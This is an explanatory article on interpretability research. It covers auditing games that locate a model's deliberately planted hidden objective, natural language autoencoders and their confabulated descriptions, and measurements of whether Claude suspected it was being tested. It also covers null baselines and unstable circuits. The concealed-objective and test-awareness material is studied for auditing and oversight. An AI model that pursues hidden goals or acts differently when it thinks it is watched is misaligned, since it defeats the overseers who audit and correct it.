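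Four other teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the objective, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data. On the fastest team, one researcher found the objective in 90 minutes. That team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active SAE features, and found one that led to the documents about reward models.

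The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find documents that revealed the model's secret, but an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found them just as well when given the same sentence. They then tried both tools on a harder problem. Searching the training data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette returned more recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model flaws, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Only this second result is evidence that SAEs add anything to semantic search.

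Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions about the tools from the results of four teams. It also points out that a real model's faults may not come from a small, searchable set of documents.

### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have both passed and failed tests of this kind, which makes them a useful case to follow in detail. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's dictionary with ordinary prose. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single token at one layer and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce

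$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations, rescaled to length one, $z$ is a description from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers turn the loss into a score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), by comparing it with $V$, the average squared distance of the activations from their overall average $\bar h$:

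$$V = \mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2,\qquad \text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{V}.$$

A reconstructor that always returned $\bar h$, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In an invented example where $V$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

About half of that FVE, 0.3 to 0.4, came from a warm start before the main training. A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to read a passage and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where the passage stops. The final descriptions keep the style of those summaries, and some of their content may also be a habit learned in the warm start.

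Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for four open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration, so other groups could run their own tests.

### False statements that a reader can catch

Many statements in an NLA's descriptions are about the text the model was processing, so anyone with the text can check them. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. Another description, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors are usually related to the text's subject. Statements about a passage's theme were true more often than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once.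 They recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes and distrusting the details.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four released NLAs from outside Anthropic. They gave a judge model only the description and asked it questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. They also asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Separately, a judge with access to the text checked every statement in the description.

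| Model that the NLA describes | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuation chosen | Statements unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Descriptions with so many unsupported statements can still be informative, probably partly because "unsupported" includes guesses about what comes next, which the text so far can't confirm even when they are right. Other statements are wrong but resemble the right answer. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". None of these is correct, but two of the surnames sound a little like the real one.

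The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training in the Claude models, but it rose as reconstruction improved when Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models.

Errors about the text can be at least partly fixed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can't use the text to check a statement that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick, so the improvement does not show whether such statements became more accurate.

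### Why a good reconstruction does not make a description true

The NLA loss measures whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation. A false description can do that, just as the nickname "Tiny" can reliably pick out the tallest man in a group of friends. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make essentially this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

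*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an extreme example, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start consisted entirely of implausible statements. It still reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the normally trained NLAs, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

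To see which statements the reconstruction depends on, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed them one at a time. If $\tilde r(z)$ is the quality of the reconstruction from description $z$, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with statement $c$ replaced by a false alternative, then the dependence on $c$ is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific statements, and only about 2% of the changes moved the score by more than 0.05. The score held up when he paraphrased the description and collapsed when he masked its content words, so it seems to depend on the general gist. The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't sensitive. It detected a topic that the activations were known to contain only 28% of the time.

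*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different experiment, which used an NLA's own reconstructor to judge between rival descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor ranked the right description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one statement falsified, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is about one and a half standard errors above guessing. A human monitor would have a harder task, because a person's impression can't be compared with the real activation as the reconstructor's output can. One weakness of the experiment is that it treated the NLA's own description as the true account, and such descriptions already contain errors.

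The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues show that when activations and reconstructions have length one, the lowest average loss that a description $z$ allows is

$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that $z$ could be describing. Suppose that there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the loss without any description is 2. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which also average to zero. The loss is still 2, although the description has halved the possibilities.

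Worse, the two copies might develop a private code in which words no longer have their usual meaning. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of standard training in a toy setting where he knew the true content of every activation. The reconstruction depended on false wording, and most of that dependence disappeared when he used a different reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. The larger NLAs don't seem to develop such codes. Paraphrasing Claude's descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï's rewriting test on a released NLA gave a similar result.

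Bazzani and Mossing tracked reconstruction and usefulness through training on Qwen3-8B. Scores on every test of usefulness improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at naming plausible methods for maths problems and at revealing the historical period of a book, though reconstruction kept improving. FVE alone is therefore not enough to choose between two NLAs.

### Editing a description to change the output

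If a description is right about what an activation does, then changing the description should make it possible to change the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description was already full of rabbits. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations at that one token:

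$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}})-AR(z).$$

At a high enough strength $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled.

A text full of mice may simply produce a vector that promotes the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for an odd number while the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, without mentioning any number that the model might answer. The resulting vector made odd numbers more common, and did so more effectively than a random vector. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not replicate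 the set-up on Anthropic's public interface.

Neither experiment quite shows that the original description was true. The vector comes from the reconstructor's outputs for two texts, and it might have changed the rhyme even if the verbalizer had produced "rabbit" by chance. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the activations outright with the reconstruction from the edited description, and Opus 4.6's rhyme did not change. The same test did change the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

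### The planted objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent audit the model with the hidden objective. Anthropic reports that the agent found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no training data, and in less than 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress over the 2025 game, in which the team without training data failed.

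The NLA's verbalizer could have drawn on its own weights instead of the activation it was given. Its training text contained nothing about the invented flaws, but it began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned about them. This possibility matters little for an auditor who only wants to find the secret, but a great deal for the claim that a particular activation represented reward-model flaws. The researchers have some evidence against this explanation, because an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, whereas a verbalizer relying only on its weights might have mentioned reward models at either layer.

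A success rate of 12% to 15% also means that failure to find anything is weak evidence. Suppose that an auditor gives even odds that a model has an objective like this one, and that each audit would find it 13% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After one unsuccessful audit, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.5\times0.87}{0.5\times0.87+0.5}\approx47\%.$$

Ten unsuccessful audits would lower it to about 20%, if they were independent, which repeated runs of the same agent are not.

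In another planted test, researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied four NLAs, without retraining them, to twelve such models. The NLAs' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. This is encouraging for auditors, who may receive a fine-tuned copy of a model and lack the resources to train a new NLA for it.

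### Agreement with other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and the SAE features active at the same token. They add that this agreement is hard to measure because the descriptions are more specific than the features. For example, an SAE feature for deception would support a description's general theme, but not its claim about whom the model meant to deceive.

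In one test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph showed features for "ends with 91" outweighing those for the tool's result. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not, and they searched for such examples and found them. This comparison is the most persuasive because the training data exist independently of any method for interpreting activations.

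When one interpretability method supplies the answer key for testing another, the key itself may be wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe SAE features, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. Their best model's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did (a simulation score of 45.6 against 43.3), so a description that disagreed with a label could be the better one. Two of their other tasks have more reliable keys, because the right answer is what the model outputs after a patch or after part of the prompt is removed, which anyone can measure.

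### Did the model suspect a test?

The best-known claims from NLAs can't be checked against a known answer. Anthropic reports that on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. The figure was 16% on tests for destructive actions, in which Claude never voiced any suspicion, and under 1% in ordinary use. Nobody can observe whether Claude had the suspicion, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis on a closed model.

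Researchers can change something that should raise or lower a model's suspicion that it is being tested, then check whether the measurement changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more natural. The measurement moved in the expected direction under steering and was generally higher on tests than in real use. Rewriting the prompts never raised it, though several of the differences were within the noise.

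These results fit the claim, but they also fit the more modest claim that the model recognises the style of a question without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. The excerpts that counted as suspicion included "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science problems). Rewriting the prompt removes both the style and the grounds for suspicion, so it can't distinguish the two claims.

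The percentages are even less certain than the direction. A transcript counted as suspicious if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens did. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the rate for transcripts would be

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

The researchers took 4% as their noise floor because 2 of 50 real coding sessions counted as suspicious. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it detected less suspicion than the model expressed in words, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the measure is good for comparing conditions, and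 that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

### From planted to natural behaviour

Published answers soon become less useful for testing an auditor that is a language model. An agent that rediscovers a famous circuit may have analysed the network, or its training data may have included the paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had not learned about the 2025 auditing game in training. Later models may well have, which would make the same test easier even if the tools had not improved. Unpublished circuits and newly planted objectives avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check the results until the answers are published.

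Planted behaviour may also be easier to find than natural behaviour, since a short, narrow burst of training can leave unusually clear traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on real users' prompts, had another model pick out surprising responses, and edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. Such experiments provide known answers for natural behaviour because they show whether an edit changes the response.

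They then asked an AI agent to predict the effect of each edit, first from the transcript alone and then with an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same with predictors from three model families, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings for the tools. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Three of the four authors work at Anthropic and helped develop NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

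The test is demanding because a capable agent can already guess a lot from a transcript, and it covers only one use of these tools, predicting the effects of edits. Bazzani and Mossing obtained a more favourable result when they asked Qwen3-8B for facts about a text's author that the corpus records, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either.

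Their other main test was closer to the one Karvonen and colleagues used. They showed Qwen a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, removed the hint to find out whether it had caused the wrong answer, and checked whether a judge could tell this from the NLA's description. Performance improved early in training and then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the method helped. One explanation they consider is that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, in which case a better description of them would not help.

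## Null baselines, variance and rival explanations

Tests with planted answers show how often a method finds something that is there, but not what it returns when there is nothing to find. If the method also produces neat labels and tidy circuits for a network that has learned nothing, then such results are weak evidence about a trained network.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found activity in parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict what the photographs showed. That analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

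*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an analysis a "dead salmon" if it returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether various summaries of its activations correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some did at the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which they expected would remove these hits.

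A correction does not help with the second example, because that result was not an accident of sampling. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. Probes on the random BERT predicted the reviewer's opinion better than guessing because even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of numbers, which lets a probe detect words like "awful". Their success does not show that the network had learned about opinions.

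To avoid this mistake, researchers can compare the trained network with randomised copies of it. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of a method on the real network, and $T_b$ its score on the $b$-th of $B$ randomised networks. Then

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 4 of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the real one, $p$ is 5/101, or just under 5%. With $B$ randomised networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 5%. The paper applies this test to three probing experiments, with 100 randomised networks in each.

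| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Compared with a simple baseline such as guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in film reviews | BERT | Much better at every layer | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Better only at the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Much better | Better by the final layers |

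At a 5% threshold, "no layer distinguishable" means that for every layer, at least five of the hundred random networks did as well as BERT. BERT's activations contain information about opinions, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that this information comes from training.

The third experiment used a different null baseline, which kept Pythia's learned word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings alone, so the later layers do add something to what the embeddings already contain. Shuffling the labels would have tested only whether the activations contain the information at all. Readers therefore need to know what a null baseline randomised before they can interpret a result that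 beats it.

More broadly, the paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Because researchers compute an explanation from a limited sample of inputs with a particular method, they should report its uncertainty and test it against named alternatives, the simplest being a randomised network. One objection is that these failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper counters that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are themselves statistical. It exempts exploratory work meant to produce hypotheses.

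### Random weights and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either keeping the embeddings or randomising them too. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

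They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

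Heap and colleagues conclude from this only that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute. They explicitly reject the stronger claim that SAE features are meaningless. A random network's input is still real text, and its activations keep much of that text's structure, so a label such as "the word 'however'" may accurately describe a feature.

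They also found a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. A feature that responds to a single token has $H=0$, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has $H=3$. In the trained models $H$ rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there become more abstract. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The measure is crude, since the noise control had high values throughout without representing anything abstract.

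The kind of data may matter too. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because many of its concepts are rare and coincide with particular words. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

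In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In one baseline they fixed the decoder at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In their main comparison, on Gemma 2 2B, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts.

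The individual results are more mixed. The first row below is for the JumpReLU SAE design and the others are for BatchTopK, with sparsity levels that differ between rows. A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average label score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
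| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version comes closest to the ordinary SAE, but it is also the least random. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations at each point, so a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to a given concept. Training could therefore raise a soft-frozen feature's similarity to a concept to about 0.6, nearly thirty times what a random direction would have. The fully frozen versions are better null baselines, and ordinary SAEs clearly beat them at reconstruction and editing. Even the fully frozen versions still have something to find, because the model is trained and the unfrozen half of the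 SAE learns from it.

The weakest measure is detecting concepts with a single feature, because a dictionary of random directions did as well on it as a learned one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Another test ran SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Feature recovery therefore depended heavily on the SAE design, but this was not visible in the reconstruction scores. Unlike real concepts, the artificial features were independent of one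 another.

### A hundred hits from nothing

Korznikov and colleagues say that random dictionaries detect concepts well partly because the dictionaries are large. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. Anyone who searches a dictionary for a feature of interest has the same problem.

Suppose that a researcher wants a feature for deception. The SAE has 100,000 features, and the researcher tests each one at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, so that an unrelated feature passes one time in a thousand. If no feature has anything to do with deception, the expected number that pass is still

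$$100{,}000 \times 0.001 = 100.$$

The researcher can look through the pages of all hundred features and publish the three with the most persuasive examples. The examples would be genuine and the reported numbers correct. A reader who saw only those three features, each with a one-in-a-thousand result, would have no reason for doubt.

Now suppose that 50 of the 100,000 features really do respond to deception and the test detects 40 of them. About 100 others pass by chance, so only 29% of the features that pass are real. The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, sets the threshold for each test by dividing the acceptable risk of any false hit by the number of tests. For a 5% risk, the threshold becomes $0.05/100{,}000$, or 1 in 2 million. This stricter threshold will probably also exclude some of the 40 real features.

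The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient because it tolerates a chosen share $q$ of false hits. The researcher sorts the $m$ features from the smallest $p$ to the largest, finds the last position $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. If the researcher tolerates 10% false hits, the 40th feature needs a $p$ of at most 1 in 25,000.

A held-out test is often easier to understand. The researcher retests the 140 features that passed, using new text and the same threshold. Of the 100 false ones, 0.1 should pass again on average. If the test again detects four in five of the 40 real ones, 32 of those 40 will pass too. This works only if the researcher fixes the label and the threshold before looking at the new text.

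Neither remedy protects against a flaw in the data. If the deceptive texts are longer than the honest ones in both samples, a feature that tracks length will pass both tests. New text from a different source is therefore better than a random half of the old text.

Correcting for selection by testing each feature separately at a threshold of 1 in 2 million would take about 2 million randomised networks. It is more practical to repeat the entire search on each randomised network and compare the best real score with the best score from each. Every search then has the same number of chances to produce a high score by luck, and 20 randomised networks can be enough.

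### The same method, a different circuit

A finding can beat a null baseline and still depend heavily on the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this dependence for circuits. They first computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small, one input at a time. A typical connection's effect varied between inputs by about half its average size. With edge attribution patching, a common and much faster approximation, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

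Researchers usually average these effects over a set of prompts and keep the most important connections as the circuit. To find out how much the circuit depends on the prompts, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew a new set of prompts at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search again, 100 times. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

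$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The circuits were more stable when the researchers generated new prompts of the same kind (0.790) or paraphrased the old ones (0.799), which corresponds to about 18 shared connections. The circuits were less stable in the two Llama models with about a billion parameters than in the much smaller GPT-2.

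Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had to complete a range of years, as in "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The search returned a circuit of 28 connections with one combination of settings and a circuit of 10 with another. Only 3 connections appeared in both, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs, so these scores give a reader no basis for preferring either.

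The results for a second task look just as dramatic but are weaker evidence. The model has to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Two of the circuits had only one connection in common, but both disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs. Few researchers would publish circuits that match the model so poorly, so their instability is not good evidence about published circuits.

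One of those two circuits had six connections, and another combination of settings produced the same six. The circuit's error was 69% with the first settings and 82% with the second, presumably because the settings also determine what replaces the rest of the network during the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, examines this problem. Researchers usually test whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour by disabling everything outside it, but they can do this in several ways. They can remove whole components or only the connections between them, and can replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores were very sensitive to these seemingly minor choices.

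The task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the choice of ablation, which determines what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Take a circuit that completes "the capital of Italy is". If the activations outside it come from "the capital of France is", they still contain the information that the answer is a city, and the circuit only has to supply the country. If they are all set to zero, the circuit has to supply everything. The same circuit could correctly score 90% in the first test and 40% in the second, so a paper that reports only one score makes a narrower claim than it may appear to.

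Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8, over at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They stress that this threshold is tentative. The index counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core might fail because its peripheral connections vary. They also tested only one family of search methods, although they expect others to have similar problems because any method must average over prompts and then choose a cutoff.

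### Several explanations that fit

Larger samples can reduce the instability that comes from noise. They can't help when two different explanations fit the network equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines it by scoring an explanation $e$ on a set of questions about the network:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right].$$

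Here $q$ is a question, such as what the model would output if a certain activation were changed, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest score.

A very small network from the paper shows how this can fail. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Three possible circuits are $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together.

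| Test | Network's output | Circuit $A$ | Circuit $B$ | Circuit $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, with $B$ forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, with $A$ forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits always give the right answers on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. Forcing each component to 1 decides among the three, because only the circuit with both components then gives the right answers.

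Ablating one component at a time would mislead a reader here. With an input of 1, removing $A$ changes nothing because $B$ takes over, and vice versa, so both would appear irrelevant. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in 2023 and named it the hydra effect. An ablation with no effect is therefore weaker evidence against a circuit than it seems, unless the researchers have also looked for a backup component.

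Whether non-identifiability matters depends on the claim. Circuits $A$ and $B$ describe the same procedure, copying the input, so either adequately explains how the network gets its answer. But deleting only one of them would not be enough to remove the behaviour. The problem is more serious when rival explanations describe different procedures. In an earlier study, Méloux and other researchers listed every possible explanation of some tiny networks and found many that fitted equally well but were incompatible, even when they accepted only the smallest circuits.

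More flexible methods can more easily score well on a model that can't do the task. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network and test the match by swapping activations. When the matching was flexible enough, they got perfect scores on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Some researchers hold that a trained network implements one particular algorithm, however hard it is to find. Non-identifiability is compatible with this view. But to recover the true algorithm, a researcher needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, and the usual tests often don't provide it.

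### When a patch opens an unused path

In the subspace patching illusion, a successful intervention leads researchers to the wrong explanation. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described it in 2023. For example, a network might receive a number $x$ and have three hidden units with activations $h_1=x$, $h_2=0$ and $h_3=x$. Its output is $2h_2+h_3$, which always equals $x$. Only $h_3$ contributes to the output, because the output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect it but is always zero.

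Suppose that a researcher patches the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, copying its value from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$. Before the patch, the activations are $(1,0,1)$. The two runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the patch moves both units, giving $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes

$$2\times 2+1=5.$$

The patch transferred the answer completely, as if the direction carried it in the normal run, even though the patch never changed $h_3$. The difference came from a unit that has no effect, and it reached the output through a unit that is normally inactive.

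Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names, and in experiments on recalling facts. To correct for them, they split a patched direction into the part that can influence the output and the part that can't, and patch only the first. In the example, that means patching only $h_2$, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the examples with advancing the field.

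Both sides accept that a successful patch can need further checking, but they disagree about what a failed split test proves. A direction that a model uses may well include a part that later layers ignore, so losing some of the effect in the test isn't strong evidence against the claim that the model normally uses that direction. If nearly all of the effect disappears, the claim needs other support, such as predictions that hold on new kinds of prompts.

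### Two accounts of the same small networks

As a reason for better auditing, Lan and colleagues cite a dispute about networks small enough to test on every possible input. The networks learn group multiplication, which means combining two operations into one. For example, a network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards and has to name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

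Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and in effect multiply the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six items. They concluded instead that the networks sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the first item to third place, and combine several of these classifications to determine the answer. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on the networks' internals.

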